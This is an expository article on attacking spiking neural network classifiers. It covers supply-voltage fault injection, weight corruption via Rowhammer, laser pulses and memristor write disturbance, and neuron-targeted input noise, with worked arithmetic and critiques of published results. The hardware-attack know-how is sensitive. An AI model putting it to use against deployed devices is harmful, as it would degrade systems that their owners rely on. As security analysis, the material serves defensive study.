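# Weight faults and targeted input noise as attacks on spiking neural networks

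## How a spiking classifier works and where it can be attacked

A spiking neural network (SNN) is an artificial neural network whose neurons exchange brief all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, instead of the continuous values used in conventional networks. Each connection has a synaptic weight, a stored number that sets how much one spike raises or lowers the state of the receiving neuron. To classify an image of a handwritten digit, the network passes spikes through its layers for a fixed number of time steps and picks the digit whose output neuron fires most often.

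Spiking networks attract interest largely because they use little power. Their neurons are silent most of the time, and a spike needs no real multiplication because the hardware reads out the weight and adds it (Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues, 2021, *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*). Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth are processors built for this kind of computation, and researchers have tried spiking networks in applications such as nerve implants, drones and robots.

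An attacker can degrade a spiking classifier by corrupting its stored weights, or by adding noise to its input that drives chosen neurons to fire or keeps them from firing. Both attacks work by altering what individual neurons compute.

### The arithmetic of one neuron

The most common model in SNNs that researchers train with deep-learning methods is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. It keeps a running sum, the membrane potential V. At every time step t the neuron loses part of the old sum and adds the weights of those inputs that have just fired:

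V[t] = λV[t−1] + Σ w·S[t]

S[t] is 1 if an input fires at step t and 0 if it does not, w is that input's weight, and the sum runs over all inputs. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the potential that remains from one step to the next; the rest leaks away. A spike from an input with a negative weight lowers the potential. When V[t] reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and its potential resets to 0. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, include the reset in the equation as a factor that removes the old potential after a spike.

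The model dates to 1907, when Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and concluded that it behaved roughly like a circuit of a resistor and a capacitor, which charges under a current and drains without one. In the discrete version, λ equals e^(−1/τ), where τ is the circuit's time constant in steps, so λ = 0.9 corresponds to a τ of about 9.5.

For example, a neuron with threshold 1, λ = 0.9 and reset to 0 might have a single input of weight 0.20 that fires at every step.

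| Step | Carried over (0.9 × previous V) | V after adding 0.20 | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | no |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.380 | no |
| 3 | 0.342 | 0.542 | no |
| 4 | 0.488 | 0.688 | no |
| 5 | 0.619 | 0.819 | no |
| 6 | 0.737 | 0.937 | no |
| 7 | 0.843 | 1.043 | yes, then reset to 0 |

After the reset, the same seven steps repeat, so the neuron fires again at step 14. The remaining six steps raise the potential to 0.937, which is not enough to fire, so the neuron fires twice in 20 steps.

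The potential n steps after a reset is w(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ). Without a threshold it would level off at w/(1 − λ), which is 2 here. Without the leak, the potential would reach 1 every fifth step and the neuron would fire four times in 20 steps, twice as often as it does with the leak.

The threshold matters more for an attack than the leak does, because a neuron can absorb a good deal of damage without any change in its output and then respond to slightly more with a full spike. At step 6 the potential is 0.063 short of firing, so a disturbance that adds 0.05 produces no extra spike at that step, while one that adds 0.07 makes the neuron fire one step early. A disturbance too small to cause a spike still stays in the potential, shrinking by a tenth at each step, until the next reset erases it.

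Some experiments use variants of this neuron. Some models subtract the threshold after a spike instead of returning to 0 (the example neuron would still fire at steps 7 and 14 if it subtracted 1 at once). Some low-power chips leave out the leak. *SpikeFI* (Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos, 2024), a software tool for simulating hardware faults, uses a model in which each incoming spike moves the potential along a smooth curve and the neuron cannot fire again for a while after a spike, a pause called the refractory period. In all of these models, an attacker can tamper with much the same things, namely the weights, the threshold and the incoming spikes.

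### From image to spikes, and from spikes to a class

An ordinary image contains no spikes, so its pixel values must be converted into them. Under direct encoding, the network receives the same pixel values, scaled to between 0 and 1, at every time step. A pixel of brightness 0.6 enters as 0.6 each time. The first layer computes weighted sums of these values, and its neurons emit the first spikes.

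Poisson encoding treats the brightness as a probability. A pixel of 0.6 fires with probability 0.6 at each step, independently of the other steps, so over 20 steps it fires 12 times on average, give or take about two. This is a form of rate coding, in which the number of spikes carries the value. (Despite the name, the procedure is a series of weighted coin tosses.)

*Revisiting Direct Encoding* (2025) calls direct encoding the predominant choice for directly trained SNNs. *Time to Spike?* (2025) gives two reasons for preferring it. First, an input neuron that either fires or stays silent at each of T steps can express only T + 1 different spike counts, so fine shades of grey need many steps. Second, random conversion turns the same picture into different spike trains on different runs, which may lead to different predictions.

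The choice of encoding also affects what happens when an attacker changes a pixel. Direct encoding passes a small change on in full at every step, whereas with Poisson encoding the change only shifts the odds of a spike. Liu and colleagues suggest that this randomness may explain why Poisson-encoded networks tend to withstand manipulated images better, though they are noticeably less accurate on unaltered ones.

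Recordings from event cameras, also known as dynamic vision sensors, don't need to be converted into spikes. Each pixel works independently and emits an event only when the brightness it measures has changed by enough. The event is positive or negative according to the direction of the change. A recording is therefore already a stream of spikes, each with a place, a time and a sign. Standard test sets include DVS Gestures, with 11 hand gestures, and N-MNIST, an event-camera version of the MNIST handwritten digits. These recordings have no grey levels to adjust, so an attacker has to add events, delete them or move them in time.

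Each output neuron stands for one class, and the neuron with the most spikes determines the answer. *STOP* (2024), a paper on training deep SNNs, uses this rule, which is the usual one. Suppose the example neuron, with its two spikes in 20 steps, is the output for the digit 3, and the neuron for 8 spikes once. The answer is 3, but two more spikes from the neuron for 8 would change it to 8.

Real margins are often wider, because training can enforce them. Eshraghian and colleagues describe a common training target in which the correct neuron fires at 80% of the steps and the others at 20%, or 16 spikes against four over 20 steps. They also list error tolerance as an advantage of rate coding, since one missing spike among many does little harm. This tolerance depends on the number of steps, and Liu and colleagues run their networks for only eight, so each neuron can fire at most eight times.

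### Where the weights come from

There are three main ways to obtain an SNN, and the method used often determines how an attacker can search for a damaging change.

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is a learning rule borrowed from biology that adjusts each weight using only the spike times of the two neurons it connects. The weight grows if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and shrinks if it fires just after. The size of the change decays exponentially with the time between the two spikes. Diehl and Cook (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, used this rule to build a digit recogniser without any teaching signal. When one of its neurons fires, it triggers an inhibitory neuron that suppresses the others, so only a few respond to any one image. However, Venceslai, Marchisio and colleagues (2020) note in *NeuroAttack*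 that unsupervised rules of this sort are effective only for shallow networks.

In conversion, developers train a conventional network with standard methods, then replace its continuous neurons with spiking ones whose firing rates stand in for the original activations. *Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) reports a test with LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network trained on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. The converted network lost only a little accuracy, and it did slightly better with constant pixel input than with Poisson input. Venceslai and colleagues also obtained their SNNs by conversion, and simulated each for 50 steps of one millisecond. An attacker who has the original network can look for weak points in it to exploit in the SNN, but only a test on the SNN can show whether they carry over intact.

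The third route trains the SNN directly by gradient descent, which relies on calculating how the output changes when a weight changes slightly. But a neuron's output is a step function, equal to 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so no useful signal reaches the weights.

A surrogate gradient gets round this. The network still computes with hard spikes when it runs, but the training procedure replaces the slope of the step with the slope of a smooth curve. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, give an introduction to the method. One widely used curve is the arctangent. With x for the distance of the potential from the threshold, V minus 1 in the example, its slope is

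α / (2[1 + (παx/2)²])

where α sets how sharply the slope peaks at the threshold. *Learning While Inferring* (2026) sets α to 2. For the example neuron that gives a slope of 0.96 at step 6, where the potential is 0.937, and 0.14 at step 1, where it is 0.2. Training therefore acts most strongly on neurons that were about to fire or had only just done so.

An attacker can use the same calculation. The gradient of the network's error with respect to a weight estimates how much damage changing that weight would do, and the gradient with respect to a pixel does the same for the pixel. These estimates are approximate because the surrogate slope is, so an attack on an SNN may fail because the gradient was poor rather than because the network was robust.

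### Three points of attack

An attacker can attack a spiking classifier through its power supply, stored weights or input. Each affects a different part of the neuron's equation.

The supply voltage is not in the equation, but on an analog chip it affects both the threshold and the size of the current pulse that each incoming spike delivers. Nagarajan, Li and colleagues simulated changes to both quantities in *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks* (2022).

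The stored weights are the values of w. Digital designs commonly keep them as binary words in on-chip memory, according to Spyrou and colleagues. Other designs use memristors, components whose electrical resistance can represent the weight. A weight fault is any accidental or deliberate change to a stored weight that training did not make. The smallest fault in digital memory is a bit flip, which changes one binary digit. A weight fault can affect every image the classifier processes while the fault lasts. It has an effect only when the input on that connection fires, because a corrupted weight multiplied by an S of 0 adds nothing.

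An attack on the input alters the spikes or pixel values that enter the device but not the device itself, so its effect ends with that image or recording. The attacker may care only about changing the final answer, not about which neurons change their behaviour. Alternatively, the attacker may use neuron-targeted noise, an input change computed to raise or suppress the firing of selected neurons.

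Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know as well as in where they enter. The attacker knows the network's structure and parameters in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, a survey by Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), adds a grey-box setting for partial knowledge. Authors apply these labels inconsistently. Venceslai and colleagues call their attack grey-box because their attacker knows the architecture and every internal parameter but has not seen the training data. Nagarajan and colleagues call the same attack white-box, which fits the definition above.

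A black-box attack can still be hard to carry out. Nagarajan and colleagues classify an attack on the chip's shared power supply as black-box because it requires no knowledge of the network, but the attacker needs control of that supply. By contrast, a white-box attack through the input may need no physical contact with the chip.

Nagarajan and colleagues end their analysis by listing attacks that their supply-voltage study did not cover: manipulated input samples that cause misclassification, faults injected into synaptic weights, and input noise aimed at specific neurons. Other researchers had already tried at least one of these attacks. The paper cites Venceslai and colleagues, who two years earlier had used input noise to trigger bit flips in stored weights.

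## How supply-voltage attacks differ from weight and input attacks

Supply glitches and corrupted weights both count as fault injection in the survey by Sorrentino and colleagues, which uses the term for disturbances of devices, memory and neural computation. But the two affect a neuron differently. A change in supply voltage shifts the neuron's threshold and the strength of all its inputs at once. For a simple neuron, this amounts to multiplying every incoming weight by the same number.

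### From supply voltage to firing time

Nagarajan and colleagues first simulated analog neuron circuits to measure how much a change in supply voltage alters the threshold and the input pulses. They then made changes of roughly that size in a software network that classifies digits.

The circuits normally run on a 1 V supply. A component called the current driver turns each incoming spike into a pulse of 200 nanoamperes. The pulse shrinks to 136 nanoamperes at 0.8 V and grows to 264 at 1.2 V, so a 20% change in supply voltage changes the pulse's current by 32%. The neuron collects these pulses on a capacitor, whose voltage serves as the membrane potential, and fires when that voltage reaches 0.5 V. This threshold also changes with the supply voltage, falling by about 18% at 0.8 V and rising by about 17% at 1.2 V.

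The simulations covered two neuron designs. The Axon Hillock neuron fires when a pair of inverters switches. The voltage-amplifier neuron compares its potential with a separate reference voltage, and has a leak and a refractory period. The table shows how long each neuron took to fire when only the pulses changed and when only the threshold changed.

| Change | Axon Hillock | Voltage amplifier |
|---|---|---|
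| Pulses 32% weaker (0.8 V) | 53.7% slower | 14.5% slower |
| Pulses 32% stronger (1.2 V) | 24.7% faster | 6.7% faster |
| Threshold about 18% lower (0.8 V) | 17.91% faster | 17.05% faster |
| Threshold about 17% higher (1.2 V) | 16.76% slower | 23.53% slower |

A low supply therefore slows a neuron through its pulses and speeds it up through its threshold.

### Five attacks on a digit classifier

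The network follows Diehl and Cook's design and runs in BindsNET, a Python library for simulating spiking networks. Its 100 excitatory neurons receive the image, and its 100 inhibitory neurons suppress them so that only a few respond. Nagarajan and colleagues trained it in one pass over 1,000 Poisson-encoded MNIST digits and report a baseline accuracy of 75.92%.

| Attack | What changed | Reported loss | Accuracy left if the loss is relative |
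|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strength of the input pulses | 1.5% | 74.8% |
| 2 | Thresholds of the excitatory layer | 7.32% | 70.4% |
| 3 | Thresholds of the inhibitory layer | 84.52% | 11.8% |
| 4 | Thresholds of both layers | 85.65% | 10.9% |
| 5 | Pulses and thresholds together, through a shared supply | 84.93% | 11.4% |

The three large losses must be relative to the baseline, because subtracting 85.65 percentage points from the baseline accuracy of 75.92% would give a negative number. They leave the network's accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. For the two small losses, it makes little difference whether the figures are relative or in percentage points.

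In the first four attacks, the worst case was a 20% reduction, which attacks 2 to 4 applied to every neuron in the targeted layers. Attack 2 did no harm when it affected less than 90% of the excitatory layer. Attack 3 had a much greater effect, which Nagarajan and colleagues attribute to the inhibitory layer being the last before the output, so that no later layer can repair the damage. But in the wiring they describe, the inhibitory neurons feed back only into the excitatory layer. A likelier explanation is that inhibition makes the excitatory neurons compete and so specialise in different digits. Without inhibition they would all tend to learn the same thing, and with constant inhibition they would hardly fire.

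The small loss in attack 1 is weak evidence that pulse strength doesn't matter. The attack covered changes of up to 20%, whereas the circuit simulation had produced a change of 32%. The attack may also have changed something other than pulse strength. Nagarajan and colleagues altered a variable called theta, which they describe as the rise in potential per input spike. According to BindsNET's *Neural model specifications*, theta is an addition to the threshold that grows each time the neuron fires. If they altered that variable, attack 1 tested the adaptation of the threshold.

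### What the longer paper changes

The same group published a longer version, *Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures* (2022), which covers seven attacks and makes clear that the fault acts while the network is learning. One new attack limits the fault to part of training. A fault lasting a quarter of training reduced accuracy by 32% when it hit both layers, 30% for the inhibitory layer alone and 28% for the excitatory layer alone. Neither paper reports the effect of changing the voltage only after normal training, so the losses come from networks that learned badly. A glitch on a trained classifier might do more or less damage.

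The other addition concerns the 85% figure. BindsNET expresses potentials in negative millivolts, as biologists do. The inhibitory neurons reset to −45 mV and fire at −40 mV, so their potential has to rise 5 mV. The excitatory neurons reset to −60 mV and fire at −52 mV, a gap of 8 mV. In the longer paper, Nagarajan and colleagues tested changes to this gap and to the threshold value separately. Changing the gap in both layers by up to 50% reduced accuracy by 2.7% at worst, while changing the threshold value by 20% reduced it by 85.65%.

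The reason is probably that a 20% change in an inhibitory neuron's −40 mV threshold is 8 mV, which is more than the 5 mV gap between its reset voltage and its threshold. If the fault lowers the threshold to −48 mV, a neuron that has just reset is already above it. If the software multiplies −40 by 0.8 instead, the threshold rises to −32 mV and the gap grows to 13 mV. Nagarajan and colleagues don't specify which of these they mean by a 20% reduction, but relative to the gap, both changes are far larger than any in their circuits. The voltage-amplifier neuron resets to 0 and fires at 0.5 V, so an 18% change in its threshold is also an 18% change in the gap.

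Changing the gap therefore matches the hardware more closely, and it did little damage. This is consistent with another result, in which a redesigned circuit held the threshold change to 5.23% and the reported loss fell to 3.49%. On the inhibitory neurons, 5.23% is about 2 mV, which is much less than the gap.

The 84.93% loss under a shared supply does not fit the other results. The longer paper attributes it to a changed gap combined with changed pulses, although each change alone caused a loss of less than 3%. The conference paper reports the same figure but has no separate method for the gap, so the number may come from the earlier experiment.

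The results are inconsistent in other ways. A fault in the excitatory layer throughout training lowered accuracy by 7.32%, yet the same kind of fault for a quarter of training lowered it by 28%. Both papers report the 75.92% baseline, but the conference paper attributes it to 1,000 training images and the longer paper to 60,000, with different learning rates. The two set-ups are unlikely to have given the same accuracy to two decimal places.

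The results show that this network fails to learn when its inhibitory thresholds are badly wrong. They are poor evidence that a 20% change in supply voltage would ruin a spiking chip, and neither paper tested such a chip.

### A threshold fault as a common scaling of the weights

Suppose a fault multiplies a neuron's threshold by ρ, for example 0.8 for a 20% reduction. The neuron now fires when V[t] reaches ρ times the old threshold, or equivalently when V[t]/ρ reaches the old threshold itself. Dividing the equation of the LIF neuron by ρ gives

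V[t]/ρ = λ·V[t−1]/ρ + Σ (w/ρ)·S[t] + b/ρ

where b is the bias, a constant that some networks add at every step. The quantity V/ρ follows the original equation with w/ρ and b/ρ in place of w and b. The reset causes no difficulty because zero divided by ρ is still zero. A neuron whose threshold falls by a factor ρ therefore fires at exactly the same steps as one that keeps its threshold and has all its incoming weights and its bias divided by ρ.

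The example neuron from the previous section had a threshold of 1, λ = 0.9 and one input of weight 0.20 that fired at every step. The neuron first fired at step 7. Lowering its threshold to 0.8 has the same effect as raising the input's weight to 0.25.

| Step | V with threshold 0.8, weight 0.20 | V with threshold 1, weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.380 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.542 | 0.678 |
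| 4 | 0.688 | 0.860 |
| 5 | 0.819, spike | 1.024, spike |

Each potential on the right is 1.25 times the one on the left. Both neurons fire every fifth step, so they fire four times in 20 steps instead of two.

Developers who convert conventional networks into spiking ones already rely on this. *Optimal ANN-SNN Conversion for Fast and Accurate Inference* (2021) derives a conversion rule for neurons that subtract the threshold after a spike. Only the ratios of weight and bias to threshold matter in this rule, so a developer can adjust either the weights and biases or the threshold. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) proves that, for leaky neurons of the same kind, scaling the incoming weights and the threshold by the same factor leaves all spike times unchanged, without any adjustment to the leak.

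A change in pulse strength also acts like a change in weight, so a pulse that is 32% weaker has the same effect as a weight that is 32% smaller. On a shared supply at 0.8 V, the pulses fall to 0.68 of their normal strength and the threshold falls to 0.82 of its normal value. The neuron then behaves as if all its weights were multiplied by 0.68/0.82, or about 0.83, and the example neuron would first fire at step 9. At 1.2 V the factor is about 1.13 and the first spike comes at step 6. The changes in pulse strength and threshold partly cancel, so a shared supply disturbs this neuron less than the change in pulse strength would alone. At 0.8 V, that change alone would delay the first spike to step 13.

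The circuit simulations allow a partial check, and only the Axon Hillock neuron matches the prediction. In a neuron without a leak, pulses that are 32% stronger should cut the firing time by 1 − 1/1.32, or 24%, and the Axon Hillock neuron was 24.7% faster. An 18% lower threshold should act like inputs that are 22% stronger, and it made the voltage-amplifier neuron 17.05% faster, but pulses that were 32% stronger made it only 6.7% faster. Nagarajan and colleagues do not explain why the stronger pulses had less effect.

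### Where the equivalence fails

The derivation requires that everything measured against the threshold scales with it. Diehl and Cook's neuron doesn't meet this condition. Its threshold adapts, and in BindsNET each spike raises it by a fixed 0.05 mV by default. A fault that scales the base threshold but not this increment has no exact counterpart in the weights. The resting and reset levels also differ from each other and from zero. In the version in *Example*, a script for the Brian 2 simulator, the effect of an incoming spike also depends on the neuron's potential at that moment.

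A refractory period that lasts a fixed number of steps does not prevent rescaled weights from reproducing the effect of a supply-voltage change, because both versions of the neuron fire and pause together. In an analog circuit, however, the length of the pause can depend on the supply voltage, and rescaling the weights cannot reproduce that change.

Learning also breaks the equivalence. STDP computes each weight change from spike times, so two neurons that fire at the same moments receive the same change. To stay equivalent, the neuron with the larger weights would need a proportionally larger change, so the two diverge after the first update. This limits how much the derivation can explain about the accuracy losses above, all of which involved learning.

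### One factor, one connection or no parameter at all

In a trained LIF network with fixed weights, a supply fault acts like scaling all of a neuron's inputs by the same factor. A focused laser can restrict the voltage change to one layer or part of one, so the factor may differ between neurons. All inputs to a given neuron still share the same factor, so an input that counted twice as much as another before the fault still does afterward.

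A weight fault can change a single connection. The fault simulator of Spyrou and colleagues can set one chosen weight to zero, which they call a dead synapse, or multiply it by any factor. Suppose the example neuron has a second input with weight −0.10. When both inputs fire at every step, the potential approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the neuron stays silent. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 makes the neuron fire at step 16. Setting the negative weight to zero instead makes it fire at step 7.

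The difference is greater when the second input is silent. The threshold fault then moves the first spike from step 7 to step 5, while the dead connection changes nothing. A weight fault can therefore leave most images unaffected and alter the response only to those that use the damaged connection, which a common factor can't do.

Input noise changes only which spikes arrive, not the weights or the threshold. Each extra spike adds its connection's trained weight, so the attacker is limited to the weights the network already has. The attack can still succeed. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes how small disturbances make neurons close to their threshold switch between firing and silence, and these switches can cascade through later layers.

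| | Supply voltage | Stored weights | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Power port, or a laser aimed at the chip | Memory that holds the weights | Scene, sensor or data stream |
| Precision | Whole chip or a region of it | Down to one connection | Individual pixels or events; neurons only indirectly |
| Persistence | While the voltage is wrong, or longer if the network is learning | Until something rewrites the weight | One image or recording |
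| Knowledge | None for a shared supply, chip layout for a local fault | None for random faults, usually the parameters for chosen ones | None for random noise, often the parameters for computed noise |

The boundaries between these attacks are less firm than the table suggests. A supply attack usually requires physical access to the device, but *PWNN* (Xu, Meschkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that injects faults remotely into cloud accelerators by deliberately wasting power. These accelerators are reprogrammable chips that run conventional AI workloads, so the result doesn't show that the same method works on a spiking processor. An attacker can also corrupt stored weights through software, for instance with Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by rapidly accessing their neighbours.

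Voltage faults may also be more precise than engineers generally assume. Dana, Monfared and colleagues (2026) note in *GlitchSnipe* that, in several studies, a glitch that should hit all circuits equally affected some parts of a chip more than others. Weight attacks, however, are often less precise in practice than in simulation. For conventional networks, *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) cites an attack that needed only one critical bit on average, but notes that attackers don't fully control where the flips land.

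How precisely an attack targets the network affects whether it can be detected. Nagarajan and colleagues propose adding a spare neuron to each layer that receives constant input and should always produce the same number of spikes. A voltage fault in the layer changes that number, but a fault in another neuron's weight does not.

How long the effect of a supply-voltage attack lasts depends on whether the chip learns in use. If the weights are fixed, a classifier returns to normal soon after the voltage does. If it learns during the glitch, the wrong spike times change many weights, and those changes remain after the voltage recovers. The attack on a quarter of the training phase is the closest available test of this.

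The knowledge an attacker needs varies most within each class of attack. Nagarajan and colleagues call their local supply attacks white-box because the attacker must know where a layer or driver sits on the chip, but knowing the weights does not help. An attacker who wants to flip the most damaging bit normally does need to know the weights. For conventional networks, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) deals with attackers who lack this knowledge. An attacker on a shared supply can adjust only the voltage, and so has little control over which wrong digit the network outputs.

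## How a stored weight is altered and what the neuron then does

A weight is a number in the neuron's equation, and a chip stores it physically, for example as charge on a capacitor or as the resistance of a thin film. The form of storage determines which weights an attacker can change, in which direction and for how long.

### A weight as eight bits

Training usually produces weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. To save memory, developers often quantise them by rounding each weight to a multiple of a fixed step and storing only the number of steps. With a step of 0.01, the example neuron's weight of 0.20 is stored as the whole number 20.

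The usual format for such signed numbers is two's complement. *ROBBIN* (2026), a study of Rowhammer attacks on neural networks, gives the formula for an 8-bit weight:

w = Δ(−2⁷b₇ + 2⁶b₆ + … + 2¹b₁ + 2⁰b₀)

Δ is the step and each b is a bit, 0 or 1. When set, bit 7, the sign bit, contributes −128, and the other bits contribute positive values. For example, 20 is stored as 00010100, or 16 + 4. With a step of 0.01, the 256 possible patterns cover weights from −1.28 to 1.27.

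Flipping bit b changes the weight by 2ᵇ steps, up or down depending on the bit's previous value. The change is 0.01 for bit 0, 0.64 for bit 6 and 1.28 for the sign bit. No flip can push the weight outside the range. Floating-point storage offers much less protection. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.2, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, turns it into about 6.8 × 10³⁷. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites simulations of conventional networks in which flips in the high exponent bits did disproportionate damage.

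### Rowhammer in DRAM

DRAM, the main memory of ordinary computers, stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds. The cells lie in rows, and repeatedly opening one row makes the rows next to it leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips, which is known as the Rowhammer effect.

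Few memory cells are vulnerable to bit flips. According to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, the physical device determines where these cells are and in which direction each one flips. *ROBBIN* adds that identical chips from the same manufacturer differ so much that the pattern of flips can serve as a fingerprint. An attacker therefore has to map the target machine's memory first, then place the victim's weights so that a suitable cell holds the bit to be flipped.

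Finding such a place is hard on the most robust memory modules but much easier on a typical one. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* considers a very robust module with one flippable bit in 100 million. The attacker has mapped one gibibyte of it, or 262,144 pages of 4 kibibytes each. A given weight bit has a fixed position within its page, so the attacker needs a page with a flippable cell at exactly that position. The expected number of such pages is 262,144 × 10⁻⁸, or about 0.0026, which agrees with the probability in the paper. The paper also cites a median of 33 flippable bits per million across 40 DDR4 modules. At that rate, the same calculation gives about nine suitable pages, or somewhat fewer after allowing for the direction of the flip.

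Researchers have used Rowhammer to corrupt the weights of conventional networks on real machines. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) distinguishes these attacks from studies that flip ideally placed bits in software. Its examples of real attacks include DeepHammer, which attacked weights in a computer's main memory, and PrisonBreak, which attacked a language model in graphics memory. An SNN is open to the same attack when an ordinary computer simulates it and keeps its weights in DRAM. Digital spiking chips commonly keep their weights in on-chip memory, which these attacks do not target.

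### Laser pulses on SRAM and flash

On-chip memory is usually SRAM, in which a small loop of transistors holds each bit without refresh while the power is on. SRAM lacks the leaking capacitors that Rowhammer exploits, but a laser pulse creates a current in the silicon that can push the loop into its other state. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes SRAM as a well-known target in which an attacker can flip single bits.

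The same paper reports an experiment on a 32-bit microcontroller with 128 kilobytes of flash memory, which holds data as trapped charge and keeps it without power. The laser turned 0s into 1s while the processor was reading the memory, and the position of the laser spot determined which of the 32 bits changed. The stored data stayed intact, so the fault affected only that read. But if a device copies its weights from flash into SRAM at startup, a wrong value from that read would stay in use until the next restart.

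This laser can change a bit from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0. A weight of 0.20 is stored as the number 20, in which bits 2 and 4 are already 1, so a pulse aimed at either of them does nothing. A pulse on the sign bit changes the weight to −1.08.

Results from a microcontroller may not hold for a neuromorphic chip. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* makes a similar point about reprogrammable chips and packaged accelerators for conventional networks, which offer different ways to inject faults, so fault rates measured on one do not carry over directly to the other.

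### Disturbance in memristor arrays

Studies of memristor attacks mostly concern ReRAM, in which a voltage changes a cell's resistance by forming or breaking a thin conducting filament in an oxide layer. The cells sit in a crossbar, a grid of row and column wires with one cell at each crossing. An input spike puts a voltage on a row, each cell in that row passes a current proportional to its conductance, and the currents add up along each column to give the sum of weighted spikes in the neuron's equation.

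A weight can occupy several cells. Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, describe accelerators in which four cells of two bits each hold one 8-bit weight. Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, represent each weight by a pair of conductances:

w = κ(G⁺ − G⁻)

where κ is a scaling factor. This arrangement has no sign bit, but it can magnify small changes. With κ = 0.01 per microsiemens, conductances of 60 and 40 microsiemens give the example weight of 0.20. If the larger conductance falls by 10%, to 54, the weight falls by 30%, to 0.14.

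Writing to one cell can disturb others. The chip applies the full write voltage to the target cell, and in a common scheme the other cells on the same row or column receive half of it, which is normally too little to change them. In *NeuroHammer*, Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues (2021) simulated an attacker who writes to the same cell many times. The current heats that cell, and the heat spreads to its neighbours. Warm cells switch more easily, so half the voltage eventually flips a neighbour. In the simulated crossbar of 25 cells, the attack needed fewer pulses when the cells were closer together, the pulses were longer or the surroundings were warmer. Staudigl and colleagues did not model the random variation of real devices, and they left a test on a physical crossbar to future work.

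In *Attacking ReRAM-based Architectures using Repeated Writes*, Joardar and Chakrabarty doubt that heat is a practical means of attack. They argue that an earlier Rowhammer-style attack on ReRAM needs temperatures above 100 °C, which could damage the system before a bit flips. Their own attack relies mainly on the half voltage. In a simulated crossbar of 128 × 128 cells, repeated writing for four milliseconds changed the resistance of other cells by a factor of up to 3.5. The affected cells need not be next to the one the attacker writes to.

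This attack works on crossbars without a transistor at each cell, because they need the half voltage to suppress stray currents that transistors would block. *It's Getting Hot in Here*, a follow-up to *NeuroHammer*, extends the heat-based attack to crossbars with transistors, again in simulation. Both attacks require the attacker to be able to write to the crossbar that holds the victim's weights. A classifier with fixed weights makes no writes after loading them, so these attacks seem better suited to a chip that several users share or one that keeps learning in use.

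Lasers and heat can also change a memristor's contribution without a write operation. *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) simulates laser pulses on a crossbar and reports targeted weight changes of about 143%. Bommana and colleagues consider a malicious user who heats one part of a shared chip to disturb another user's weights. They cite measurements on a fabricated 32 × 32 crossbar, where the ratio of on-state to off-state conductance fell by 40% between 300 and 400 kelvin. They simulated the attack itself, using conventional networks. The measurements show that the cells are sensitive to heat, but not that a user could heat someone else's cells by that much.

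| Memory | What holds the value | Route to a fault | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | Charge on a capacitor | Rowhammer | Attacks on real computers running conventional networks |
| SRAM | State of a transistor loop | Laser pulse | Single-bit flips in ordinary chips |
| Flash | Trapped charge | Laser pulse during a read | Experiment on a microcontroller |
| Memristor array | Resistance of a cell | Repeated writes, laser or heat | Circuit simulation; heat sensitivity measured on a real crossbar |

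None of these experiments changed a weight on a neuromorphic chip. Sorrentino and colleagues likewise report in their survey that fault-injection demonstrations on fabricated neuromorphic hardware remain limited and most of the evidence comes from simulation.

### Fault models in software

Most researchers study weight faults by changing the weights in a simulated network rather than on a chip, then measuring what happens. SpikeFI, a simulator by Spyrou and colleagues, offers four models of a faulty connection, each replacing the weight w with a faulty value ŵ. For the perturbed synapse, the table uses a halving and an increase of 143%, the size of the change Rahman and Burleson report.

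| Fault | Faulty weight | Spikes of the example neuron in 20 steps (normally 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Dead synapse | ŵ = 0 | 0 |
| Saturated synapse | ŵ far above or far below w | 20 for ŵ = 10; 0 for ŵ = −10 |
| Perturbed synapse | ŵ = ρw | 0 for ρ = 0.5; 6 for ρ = 2.43 |
| Bit-flipped synapse | ŵ = Q⁻¹(Q(w) ⊕ 2ᵇ) | depends on the bit |

In the last formula, Q converts the weight to its stored whole number, ⊕ 2ᵇ flips bit b, and Q⁻¹ converts the result back to a weight. (The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ.) For the example weight and b = 6, the calculation runs:

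0.20 → 00010100 → 01010100 → 0.84

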